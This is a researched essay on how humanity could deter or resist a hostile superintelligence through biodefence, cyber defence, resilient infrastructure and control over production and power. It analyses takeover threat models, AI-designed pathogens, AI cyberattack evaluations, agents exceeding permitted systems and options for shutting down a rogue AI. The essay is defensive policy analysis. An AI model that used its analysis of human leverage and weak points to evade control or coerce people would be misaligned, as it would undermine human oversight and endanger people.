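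To detect outbreaks, the plan relies on metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for known diseases. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, which Snyder-Beattie's programme funds, does this with wastewater from more than 20 American sewer systems. He expected that, by the end of 2025, it would be able to detect a new pathogen before 1% of the population (more than three million people in the United States) had caught it. If infections doubled every three days, the outbreak could grow from 1% to half of the population in another 17 days. Detecting it at 0.1% would take roughly ten times as much sequencing and would give people only ten more days of warning.

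Ten days could be enough to hand out respirators from a warehouse, though they would make little difference to a vaccine programme. Detection is most useful against a disease that spreads for months or years without symptoms, like the weapon in *AI 2027*. An AI that knew people were sequencing sewage in every large city could not count on an attack going unnoticed.

Medical countermeasures are the weakest pillar in the short run. The first COVID vaccines took almost a year, and even the international target of 100 days would be too slow for the fastest-spreading diseases. Snyder-Beattie noted that the omicron variant of COVID infected about 80% of China's population within six weeks. An intelligent attacker could also design a pathogen to evade existing drugs and vaccines.

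He is more hopeful about the long run because of his "wrench hypothesis". Anything that copies itself needs delicate machinery to take in nutrients and build new parts, so there should always be some molecule that jams the machinery without harming people. The defender also moves second and can use ten such molecules instead of one. But he called the idea speculative and said nobody could build a defence based on it in the two and a half years he had set for the rest of the plan.

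### Why the masks have to exist beforehand

Snyder-Beattie prefers simple measures partly because a filter blocks particles of a given size whatever they are, so it works without anyone identifying the pathogen first, however cleverly it was designed. Simple things are also easier to make by the hundred million. He expects AI to speed up design work more than manufacturing, which favours the attacker. Even if the smartest AIs were on humanity's side, a less capable hostile one might design new pathogens faster than its opponents could manufacture masks and filters.

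This undercuts Buterin's suggestion that the world's second-strongest AI could fit out every building by 2030. In the online discussion of Buterin's essay, Kokotajlo agreed that careful preparation could foil any particular method of attack, including bioweapons, and that a company with a friendly superintelligence could build the countermeasures quickly enough. But he doubted whether there would be such a company close enough to the leader, and thought even a six-month gap was probably too big. Tom Davidson, another participant, thought six months would be tolerable, since both a takeover and a big construction programme would take years. Respirators already in people's homes avoid much of this dispute because they don't depend on a friendly AI keeping up or on a hostile one being honest about its research.

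Who gets the respirators also matters. The AI wins a war when people can no longer resist, which could happen while billions of them are still alive. Snyder-Beattie pointed out that in a fight against an AI many more people than usual might need to go to work, for instance to deal with cyberattacks or shut down data centres. Protecting these workers lowers the AI's chance of winning directly, while protecting everyone else mostly reduces the harm a war would do to people, which lets them refuse a bad deal. Stockpiling masks for soldiers and power workers first would therefore reduce p the most, but a government that had protected only them would still be open to blackmail.

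### What exists in 2026

Very little of this is in place. When Snyder-Beattie gave his interview in 2025, the US Department of Defense had ordered some elastomeric respirators, and he knew of no other large orders. His team was still setting up a non-profit to make and distribute the respirators. Nobody was working full-time on improvised protection for buildings.

In January 2026 Wiblin interviewed Richard Moulange, then at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and asked how much defensive technology people were building. "We're barely starting," Moulange said, but he reported that several vaccines against whole families of viruses, such as all influenzas or all coronaviruses, had reached the middle and late stages of clinical trials. He suggested giving them to soldiers and essential workers in advance, so that an attacker would know that even a new virus might not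 bring society to a halt. This would work only for viruses related to the ones the vaccines cover.

A workshop report from CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, concluded in April that the technology for a strong defence was largely available but that nobody had yet combined it into a layered system. In July the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) warned that no single measure could close the gaps AI creates, because people can modify open models and because the usual screening can miss AI-designed genetic sequences. The commission's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) recommends that the United States invest in AI-enabled disease surveillance, diagnostics and medical countermeasures, but these measures won't deter anyone until somebody funds them.

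RAND, an American policy research institute, published a list of nine strategies in August. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* gives their four aims as controlling access to dangerous information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse, and deterring attacks. RAND counts ordinary public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, which is similar to Snyder-Beattie and Buterin's argument about AI. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Steph Guerra worked on biodefence policy in the White House before leading the study. She told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

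RAND is mainly concerned with people who use AI to make weapons, and not all of its strategies would work against an AI acting for itself. Hiding dangerous data would do little to stop a superintelligence that could work out the same information on its own. Controlling materials looks more promising. Moulange argued that even a superintelligence would need a laboratory, equipment, DNA and probably people to do the work, and that somebody could refuse to supply each of these. Companies that make DNA could screen every order, perhaps with help from older AI models that can recognise dangerous orders. The Commission's warning applies here too, since an AI able to design a new pathogen may also be able to disguise the order. Screening also wouldn't stop an AI that already runs its own laboratories, like the one in *AI 2027*, because it doesn't need to order anything.

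Some security specialists doubt that denial will keep working even against human attackers. The Belfer Center at Harvard argues that deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment are increasingly insufficient, because AI, cheap DNA synthesis and automated laboratories are giving many more people access to dangerous capabilities. A commentary in War on the Rocks adds that an adversary can now use computers to design threats that evade disease surveillance and defeat stockpiled drugs. This is a good reason not to rely on sequencing and medicines alone, but a much weaker objection to masks and filters, which don't depend on identifying the threat.

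### Where the defences fall short

The plan is least reliable against organisms that live in the environment instead of passing from person to person. The example that worries biologists most is mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Their molecules would be mirror images of the ones in all known life, so the immune systems of people, animals and plants might not recognise them. Snyder-Beattie put the chance that a release would be catastrophic at between 10% and 80%. Quarantine would be useless if the bacteria were in the soil and the trees. People would need respirators outdoors and filtered air indoors, and he could not say whether a 100-fold reduction in exposure would be enough. There would also be too few antibiotics, since all of American production would cover only about a tenth of the country's population.

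Buterin says his estimate doesn't cover mirror life, but he doubts that mirror life could produce the sudden, clean victory in *AI 2027*. He may be right about the speed, since Snyder-Beattie also expects it to spread slowly through plants, though insects and travellers could carry it much faster. But a slow spread gives little protection against an AI that can wait. The best protection is probably that almost all of the scientists who once hoped to build mirror bacteria now agree that nobody should. Moulange gave the usual estimate that the technology is at least ten years away, and said that some leading biologists fear AI could shorten this.

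An AI could also attack more than once. Snyder-Beattie's plan assumes that somebody will find and stop the attacker after the first outbreak. He thinks this is reasonable for a terrorist group or a small country, because the whole world would turn on it. He is less sure about an AI, which might be running on many hidden servers and could be directing people to make what they believe are medicines while it prepares the next weapon. Masks would still work in the second and third outbreaks, but vaccine development might have to start over each time, and people would get tired.

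When Wiblin asked about the plan's biggest weaknesses, Snyder-Beattie named human error and then the possibility that an AI would combine a disease with cyberattacks or drones that hunt people down. A family sealed in a filtered house is protected from airborne disease but easy for a drone to find. He also said that the plan isn't robust to a nuclear war followed by a biological attack, the order in which the Soviet Union intended to use these weapons.

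Many of the defences also depend on things that an AI could attack separately. Fans and filters need electricity. Some COVID vaccines needed more than 200 components from many countries. Snyder-Beattie's team calculated that if every crop died, the United States could feed its population for 500 years on edible bacteria grown on natural gas, but this would take about $500 billion of new infrastructure and 6% of the country's electricity. A respirator needs no power, but its owner still needs food and clean water, and somebody has to keep the water pumps running.

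## What do cyber defence and resilient infrastructure add?

Computers control most water pumps, along with the fans that push filtered air into buildings, the machines that sequence sewage and the plants that make vaccines. An AI that broke into all of these computers could undo much of a country's biodefence without having to get past the filters. Cyber defence is meant to keep the AI out, and resilient infrastructure limits the damage if it gets in.

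Cyber defence and resilient infrastructure protect the benefits of other defences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that biodefence lowers the AI's chance of winning a war (p) from 98% to 85%, but the AI has a 60% chance of switching the biodefence off before it attacks. Its overall chance of winning is then about 93% (0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.85), so more than half of the benefit is lost.

### Local control and shared software

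Vitalik Buterin sets three conditions for his defences. The two that matter most here are local control of physical security and defences that the leading AI can't hack all at once. The third is a public still willing to defend itself, which depends on how persuasive the AI is.

Buterin thinks control over physical security could become more local or less. Some police forces have a strong national command and others answer to their own towns. If AI forces governments to rebuild physical security from scratch, he thinks a lot will depend on what they choose in the next few years. They could get lazy and all rely on one contractor (he names Palantir), or they could combine local technology with open-source tools.

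Buterin would also rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down the wolves, because a powerful AI could capture a central system of surveillance and force and use it to attack. Kokotajlo thought this might be the only policy on Buterin's list that he disagreed with. He pointed out that societies deal with murder by hunting down murderers, since giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. That is true of murder, but a country has far fewer waterworks than people, so protecting every waterworks is more practical.

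Local control achieves little if every locality buys the same software. Suppose each of ten regions has an 80% chance of losing its defences to a hack (another invented figure). If they all run one system with the same flaws, the AI has an 80% chance of taking all ten. If each break-in succeeds or fails independently, that chance falls to about 11% (0.8^10), but the AI still has a 68% chance of taking at least eight. With defences this weak, varied software mostly changes the likely outcome from total takeover to the capture of most regions. Two regions that still have power, weapons and working laboratories can at least bargain.

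Real systems always have something in common. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw that one of the company's AI models found in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The model built an attack that could forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity. A 10% chance that the ten regions share a flaw that opens all of their defences would raise the chance of an attacker breaching all ten from 11% to about 20%. Regions that all use the same AI for defence could also share a weakness.

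### Buterin's case for the defender

Buterin argues that if developers have bug-finding tools similar to an attacker's, they can search their code before releasing it and remove the flaws the attacker would have found. He accepts that a superintelligent bug finder would find plenty of flaws if only the attacker had one. Many people who work in cyber security instead think attackers will always get in, so defenders can only patch quickly and keep some flaws undisclosed to threaten attackers with.

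This works if the developer's search is about as good as the attacker's. If the attacker has a much better AI, flaws that only it can find will remain. *Formal verification* can address this through mathematical proof. Programmers write a specification, an exact description of what a program must do, and then prove that the code meets it for every possible input. If the specification is right and the machine works as the proof assumes, the code has no flaws for even a superintelligence to find.

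Such software exists, including seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, which translates programs into machine instructions (*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, 2026). But proofs take a lot of work. According to *PROMISE* (2026), another verified system, CertiKOS, has nearly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 7,000 lines of core code. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that verification is still rare in the systems people use.

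AI may lower the cost of verification. Inabinet (2026) reports in *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* that Buterin now expects AI-assisted verification to become one of the most important tools in cyber security. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) argues that the best models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof. In April, however, *PROMISE* still judged AI methods far from able to handle large projects.

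Verification is also useful when people can't trust their AIs. The AI proposes a proof, and a program with no AI in it checks every step, so a false proof from a hostile AI should fail. However, an AI that writes both the specification and the proof can prove something true but useless, so *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* recommends that people review and test specifications more carefully than ever.

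Thane Ruthenis was more pessimistic in the discussion that Kokotajlo opened. He argued that if a superintelligence gave humans mathematically verifiable tools, it would design them to exploit bugs in the proof checkers or predictable mistakes in how people understand what the tools do. A proof checker can be small enough for many people to examine, so its bugs may be manageable, but mistakes in how people understand the tools are harder to rule out.

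Nobody will prove every program correct, so Buterin also relies on isolation, which keeps the code that must be correct small and separate from everything else. A water company's pump controller might have a few thousand lines of proven code, but this protects the pumps only if the billing software cannot send them commands. He wants the same standard for hardware, with critical parts made on production lines whose output people can verify.

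Buterin expects flaws to survive in code whose purpose is hard to define and in code that doesn't matter much for security. He thinks the systems that keep people alive fall into neither category.

His evidence is thin. Part of it is a trend line for bugs per thousand lines of code, which he took from an AI-generated survey. He also argues that if the 100 million superintelligent copies in *AI 2027* couldn't write code without such flaws, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario claims. That is a fair point against the scenario, but in the scenario those copies are working against the defenders.

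### How good the attackers were in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates the attack would take a human about 20 hours. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16.

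A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a second network, built around industrial control systems, that no model had solved before. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models beat that trend.

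These attackers had an easier job than real ones because they started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and they faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended companies by itself, but says it can't tell whether the model could break into well-defended systems. Small water and power companies may well be weakly defended. In 2026, AI agents also went beyond the systems they were allowed to touch in tests, and AISI called the behaviour it had seen possible, sustained and new.

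*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI attacker on simulated networks with and without AI defenders. The attacker took between 41% and 100% of its targets when the networks were undefended, and between 0 and 55% when AI defenders were working at the same time. In a military exercise with 16 machines, it took all of them without defenders and none with them. In a simulated business network, it still got past the defenders, but it progressed at a third of its earlier speed and took 45% fewer machines.

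The experiment also bears on whether a weaker AI can hold off a stronger one, as Buterin's argument requires. A small model could capture almost nothing as an attacker, but it defended the simpler networks as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In the business network it detected the intruder ten times faster than Opus, but it didn't replace the stolen passwords and it locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence. A weaker defender may therefore be good enough for simple, well-prepared networks but useless in complicated ones. Several of the researchers work for security companies, so independent tests would be valuable.

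One set-up in the experiment gave a single defending AI full control over every machine. This is convenient, but it conflicts with Buterin's condition about local control, because anyone who controls that AI also controls the network. If the defender were misaligned, it would already control the network without having to hack anything.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that leading AIs could complete a fair share of realistic attacks, but they missed hidden weak points, performed inconsistently between attempts and left warning signs under defensive pressure. Those warning signs matter for deterrence, because an AI could lose governments' trust if a break-in were detected. A superintelligence would presumably leave fewer warning signs, though it would also need to stay hidden in far more places.

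### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, objected in the discussion of Buterin's essay that societies don't usually build defences before they need them. Two programmes in 2026 are partial exceptions. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation early access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved defenders access to its cyber models.

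The head start is short, though. AISI found in 2025 that models anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones at cyber tasks, and the gap has narrowed since. It is unclear whether it will stay that narrow after the jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought.

Within weeks, about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic. The company also searched open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what has happened to these flaws:

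| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without outside review, so some may be false alarms. A patch also protects people only once they install it.

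By 22 May, 1,596 flaws had been reported and 97 patched, according to Coopersmith's (2026) message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The share patched doubled from 6% to 12% in just over five months, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. The true growth may be larger, since the November totals leave out many reports that turned out to be duplicates (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

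Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research showing that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year. Both companies now describe patching as the bottleneck.

Outsiders can't fully check Anthropic's figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that almost none of the flaws had patches and criticised Anthropic for not releasing details. The security company VulnCheck found mismatches in the published data. It also found 18 flaws that had been fixed before Anthropic reported them, which suggests others can find the same flaws independently. A hostile AI could presumably find many of the unpatched ones too.

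Flaws are more likely to be fixed when the people searching the code also own it. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. The UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which nine government organisations used AI to search their public code. They found 407 weaknesses and fixed all the critical ones. The AI cost £13,000, about £32 per weakness, not counting staff time.

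OpenAI reports much larger numbers for its security tool. By June, people had marked more than 70,000 of the tool's findings as fixed, and automatic checks had classed over 500,000 as fixed. These are the company's own counts, and some of the findings may be trivial.

So far, the evidence supports Buterin's view for code whose owners can search it for flaws and have the staff to fix them. It is much less encouraging for old software that nobody has the time or authority to fix, and attackers can choose to target that software first.

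### Defenders need permission

When Anthropic finds a flaw in somebody else's program, it has to wait for the program's maintainers to fix it, while an attacker who finds the same flaw can act without waiting for anyone. This problem would be more serious in a fight between AIs. A hostile AI could copy itself onto hacked servers, spend stolen money and trick people into working for it. An AI that worked for a law-abiding company couldn't do these things, even to stop the hostile one. If the hostile AI gained power entirely by lawful means, the defender might have no right to stop it.

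Lawful defenders have some compensating advantages. They can work openly with the police, ask governments for money and equipment, and explain their work to the public. The law can also give them wider powers. In 2021 a US court allowed the FBI to remove hackers' back doors from hundreds of private computers without asking the owners first. But a defensive AI with a general right to enter private computers would be very dangerous if it were misaligned.

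Several imperfect defences can make up for one another's gaps when an attack has to get past all of them. But an attacker can choose where to strike, and if a single route is enough for a takeover, perhaps through a missile system or a laboratory that makes pathogens, good defences elsewhere won't help. This is an argument for spending first on protecting the few systems that could each make a takeover possible, and for keeping them separate from other systems.

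### After a successful attack

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They used stolen passwords and the companies' own control systems to open circuit breakers at dozens of substations, then disabled equipment that the operators needed to close the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and the power was back within about six hours.

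Proven-correct control software might not have prevented this, because the hackers used ordinary commands. A control program has to let an authorised operator cut the power, and it can't always detect when someone else is using that operator's password. Buterin's exception for code whose purpose is hard to define applies to at least some of the systems that keep people alive.

Manual fallback worked because the substations still had hand-operated switches and crews who knew how to use them. A more automated company might have neither. The attack also hit only three companies. If an AI hit every electricity company in a country on the same night, there would be too few crews to cover the substations, and restoring power could take days or weeks. Hospitals and water pumps would need generators and fuel for that long.

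This kind of staying power lowers the cost of war to humans (c_H). In the hardened world of the earlier bargaining example, the AI wins a war 85% of the time. If a long failure of water and power raised c_H to 0.12, war would be worth only 0.03 to humans, and they would do better to accept an offer of 6% than to fight. If hand-operated pumps and stored food kept c_H at 0.05, war would be worth 0.10, and they could refuse the same offer.

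In the unhardened world, the AI wins 98% of the time, so a war would be worth only 0.02 to humans even if the fighting did them no damage. Resilience therefore adds most when humans also have a real chance of winning.

Repair crews cannot fix some kinds of damage by hand. A large power transformer can weigh hundreds of tonnes and is usually built to order, and delivery may take years. Russia has attacked Ukraine's power stations and substations with missiles and drones since October 2022. Ukraine has kept fighting through long blackouts, partly because other countries sent transformers and generators. In a war between a superintelligence and all of humanity, there might be no safe country left to send replacements. Spare transformers, like respirators, would have to be stockpiled beforehand, preferably in many places.

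Separate regional grids limit how far a failure spreads. When a blackout hit about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario in August 2003, Quebec kept its power because its links with neighbouring grids don't pass on that kind of disturbance. But separation makes it harder to get help. Texas has only weak links with the rest of the American grid, so it could import little electricity when extreme cold shut down its power plants in February 2021. Regions that normally share power but can disconnect and run alone would have both advantages, if each has enough generators and staff to restart without outside help.

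Communications need the same variety. Wiblin and Harris report that Buterin counts Starlink, the satellite internet service, as a resilience technology. It would keep working if an attacker cut the cables on the ground, but one company runs it, so an AI that broke into that company's control systems might cut off every user at once. Local radio networks carry much less information, but an attacker would have to disable them one by one. The electricity grid is a riskier target for an AI than the telephone network, because the AI's own data centres may depend on the grid.

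## How much leverage does control over physical production give?

AI systems depend on people for more than electricity. Their computers also need cooling, and technicians to replace parts that fail. New computers need chip plants, which need machine tools, very pure quartz and dozens of metals. People have to mine the raw materials and ship all these supplies around the world. An AI that stopped cooperating with humans would need robots to do this work, or people willing to keep doing it.

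Ajeya Cotra, who works for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed a test of AI self-sufficiency in January 2026. A population of AIs passes if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. She thought it clear that no AIs could yet do this.

An AI's cost of fighting (c_A) stays high while it depends on humans for physical production. In the hardened world of the earlier example, c_A is 0.10 and an AI that holds 80% stays at peace. If robots cut c_A to 0.02 and nothing else changed, war would be worth 0.83 to the AI and it would attack. The largest share humans could hold out for in a deal would fall from 25% to 17%. The robots would probably also raise the AI's chance of winning.

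A plague is also a poor weapon for an AI that depends on people, because it would kill the engineers who keep the AI's power stations running. This dependence gives much less protection against an AI that wants to rule people without killing them. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on humans for important physical work. They could also become self-sufficient by tricking or forcing people into building what they need.

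### What would run out first

Cutting off an AI's electricity would disrupt it within days, while closing the chip plants might not do so for years. Data centres usually have batteries that last for minutes and enough diesel for a day or two, and a tightly packed hall of AI chips can overheat within minutes if its cooling stops. The chips themselves last for years, and an AI planning to break from human control could stockpile spares. Closing the plants would limit how much the AI could grow, but it would be too slow to stop an AI that expects to win in a few months.

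In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss how hard it would be to run the chip plants without their staff. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things about particular machines that aren't in any textbook. Cotra expects AIs to learn much of this beforehand, since companies can make money by training them to do such jobs, and to work out the rest by trial and error. But a wafer takes roughly three months to go through an advanced plant, so even a brilliant experimenter would spend a lot of time waiting for results.

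### How many people an AI would need

Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on the work of tens of millions of people. Lee adds that these people have to be in the right places, so if an AI needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a typical job and hire a person to do the rest.

A small remainder like this barely slows economic growth. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that if humans still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could help with the last one. But the remainder matters a great deal for bargaining. If production can't continue without that one task, the people who do it can stop production even though they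 do only 5% of the work.

As automation spreads, though, fewer people have to cooperate for production to continue. An AI would struggle to bribe or guard ten million workers in a hundred countries. If it needed only a thousand, it would have to win over one person in every eight million. Cotra says that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors become very important. Humans could therefore lose their leverage well before AIs are self-sufficient.

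Lee doubts that a few thousand people would ever be enough, because the jobs are so widely scattered. He can, however, imagine an AI running a whole society through workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what it tells them. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace those workers cheaply, and he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. But delivery drivers already take instructions from an app, so an AI that paid well might not meet much resistance.

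### How long the leverage could last

Cotra thinks AIs might become self-sufficient within five years, and more likely than not will within ten. Lee puts the chance of this within 20 years at less than 10%. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Much of this gap comes from their views on robots. Lee points to Starship's pavement delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere when he wrote about them six years earlier but still haven't. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow can't replace a worker who lasts 30 years. Cotra thinks software limits robots more than hardware does, so better AI could make existing designs useful quite suddenly. A superintelligence would presumably solve the software problem, so Lee's stronger argument here is about manufacturing and repair.

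*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, along with 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robotic arms and 16 million drones. Humanoid output has been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gear units that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world makes enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year, assuming none go to other uses.

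Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand rises sharply at the end of 2027. Much of 2028 is spent building factories, which takes six to nine months in China at best and two years or more in most Western countries. They think that by the end of 2030 the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

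Other researchers have estimated how fast industry could grow once it needed no human labour. Binder used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He found that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years if he allowed for construction time. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, also estimates a doubling time of about a year for robot factories. It describes an earlier stage in which AIs direct human workers, and a later one in which microscopic machines copy themselves within days or weeks. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses a similar sequence and the case for doubling times of a week.

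| Estimate | Doubling time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière: humanoid output on the current trend | 6 months | The 2022–2025 trend continues from a tiny base |
| Denain and Rivière: arms, drones and wheeled robots after a surge in demand | 10 to 16 months | Production speeds up as it has in wartime; people run the factories; robots don't build robots |
| Binder: fully automated economy | About 1 year | AI can do all human work; American production methods of 2017; all output goes into growth |
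| Binder: the same economy with half of its output reinvested | 20 months | People consume the other half |
| Davidson and Hadshar: robot factories | About 1 year | AI does all the thinking; physical technology stays as it is today |

The one-year figures describe an economy that already runs without people. They show how fast an AI could outgrow its opponents after human leverage has gone, not how much time humans have left. Humans keep that leverage as long as the factories building their robot replacements still depend on people.

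A rough calculation with partly invented numbers suggests how long that could take. Suppose the AI needs 20 million humanoids, one for each worker it has to replace, and factories make 200,000 in the first year, about the yearly rate Denain and Rivière project for the end of 2027. If output doubles every year, the total after n years is 200,000 × (2ⁿ − 1), or 12.6 million after six years and 25.4 million after seven, so the AI has enough during the seventh year. It would have enough early in the fifth year if output doubled every six months, and during the eleventh if output doubled every two years.

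Denain and Rivière's figures for 2030 imply a doubling every six to twelve months, which would give humans between four and seven years of leverage from the start of mass production. The number of robots the AI needs makes little difference. If each robot worked round the clock and replaced four people, the AI would need only 5 million robots, but with yearly doubling it would still have to wait until the fifth year. Breakdowns would lengthen the wait, and robots that build other robots would shorten it.

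Binder's own model has robot production growing faster, from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. But he expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital. Electricity may therefore remain useful to control after robots become plentiful.

### Who owns the factories

Humans could try to keep their leverage by limiting automation. Cotra's test depends on both what AIs can do and what people let them do. An AI that knows how to run a power station isn't self-sufficient if people still run all the power stations. But she expects companies to automate every step of AI production as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation or habit will delay them by more than a couple of years. Binder thinks a ban would be very hard to maintain, because factories would move to the nearest state or country that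 allowed them. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to build human-level AI and still end up dominating industry.

Binder's arithmetic about one task in 20 suggests a rule that would limit industrial growth less. Governments could let robots do nearly everything but keep people at a few essential steps, such as servicing the machines that print circuits onto chips. Industry would grow almost as fast, and the people at those steps could still stop it. They would probably have this veto only for a while, because an AI that already knew how to do the work would only have to seize the plant and bring in its own robots.

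Dispersed ownership can strengthen or weaken human leverage, depending on whether the owners make different parts or the same one. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI needs ten different parts from ten companies, and each company has an independent 50% chance of giving in to it. The AI's chance of getting all ten parts is about one in a thousand. If all ten companies instead make the same part, the AI needs only one to give in, and the chance of that is about 99.9%.

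Humans have most leverage where a few trustworthy companies control a step that nobody can skip. Advanced chip production is close to this today, because AI companies rely heavily on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Building similar plants in many countries would be sensible protection against an earthquake or a war over Taiwan, but it would also give an AI more suppliers to approach. Relying on a single supplier has its own risk, because a hostile AI that gained control of it would have everything it needed. In either case, tracking where finished chips go would make it harder for an AI to hoard them.

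### Would humans pull the plug?

Switching off the AI's power supply is faster than cutting off its supply of chips, but the threat works only if the AI believes humans would go through with it. That depends largely on how much a shutdown would harm humans. Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines three drastic measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice: nuclear explosions in space, a worldwide internet shutdown, and AI programs that hunt down the rogue AI or use up the computing power it needs.

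A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions. The walls of data centres would probably shield much of the equipment inside, while the power grid could be badly damaged. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer's test is whether the pulse would harm the AI's plans more than humanity's efforts to survive. An AI with shielded robots and good backups might survive with little damage, and people would then have crippled their own power and communications when they needed them.

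Shutting down the internet would disrupt industrial controls, finance, emergency services and armed forces, and the shutdown would probably be incomplete. Twelve organisations run the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and nine are headquartered in the United States. The US government might be able to stop those servers, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Disabling the 10 or 20 biggest exchange points and some important undersea cables might disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private cables would still carry some, and the AI would keep running on every machine it had already reached.

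Vermeer thinks programs that hunt a rogue AI are more likely to work than the other options, though they are highly speculative. A program with enough freedom to beat a rogue AI might also escape human control. He concludes that existing tools probably offer no effective solution.

His conclusion is about a particularly bad case, in which the AI may already be able to function without human maintainers and has spread, or soon will, around the world. By then, humans have lost most of the leverage described here. He also does not assess local measures, although he suggests that cutting power to a group of data centres or a region might be better than a pulse when the targets are known.

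Local measures make more believable threats because they cost less. Suppose an AI demands another 10% of everything at stake, and humans can defeat the demand with either of two shutdowns. A worldwide shutdown would cost them 30%, so they would do better to give in, and the AI can work this out. Cutting power to the AI's own data centres would cost them 2%, so they would do better to refuse and pull the switch. (These figures are invented too.)

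However, humans have to know where to cut off supplies. An exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* asked participants to advise the US president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of the main needs that emerged was working out who was responsible. A government that can't tell which AI is attacking, or where it is running, can only threaten actions that would also do serious harm to its own country.

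*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. A shutdown threat is useful only in the first kind, and preparation can make a shutdown less disruptive. Vermeer recommends that governments agree on plans before a crisis, so that they can respond locally and quickly without taking drastic action alone. Disruption would be reduced further if hospitals and waterworks had practised working without the internet.

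### A secure country against a robot army

Control over production also determines who has the bigger army. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Kokotajlo argued that France would need both a power grid that a superintelligence can't hack and the ability to beat the robots and drones of Consensus-1, which by that point in the story come from the factories of both the United States and China. Otherwise, he thought, the AI would still win the war, only less suddenly.

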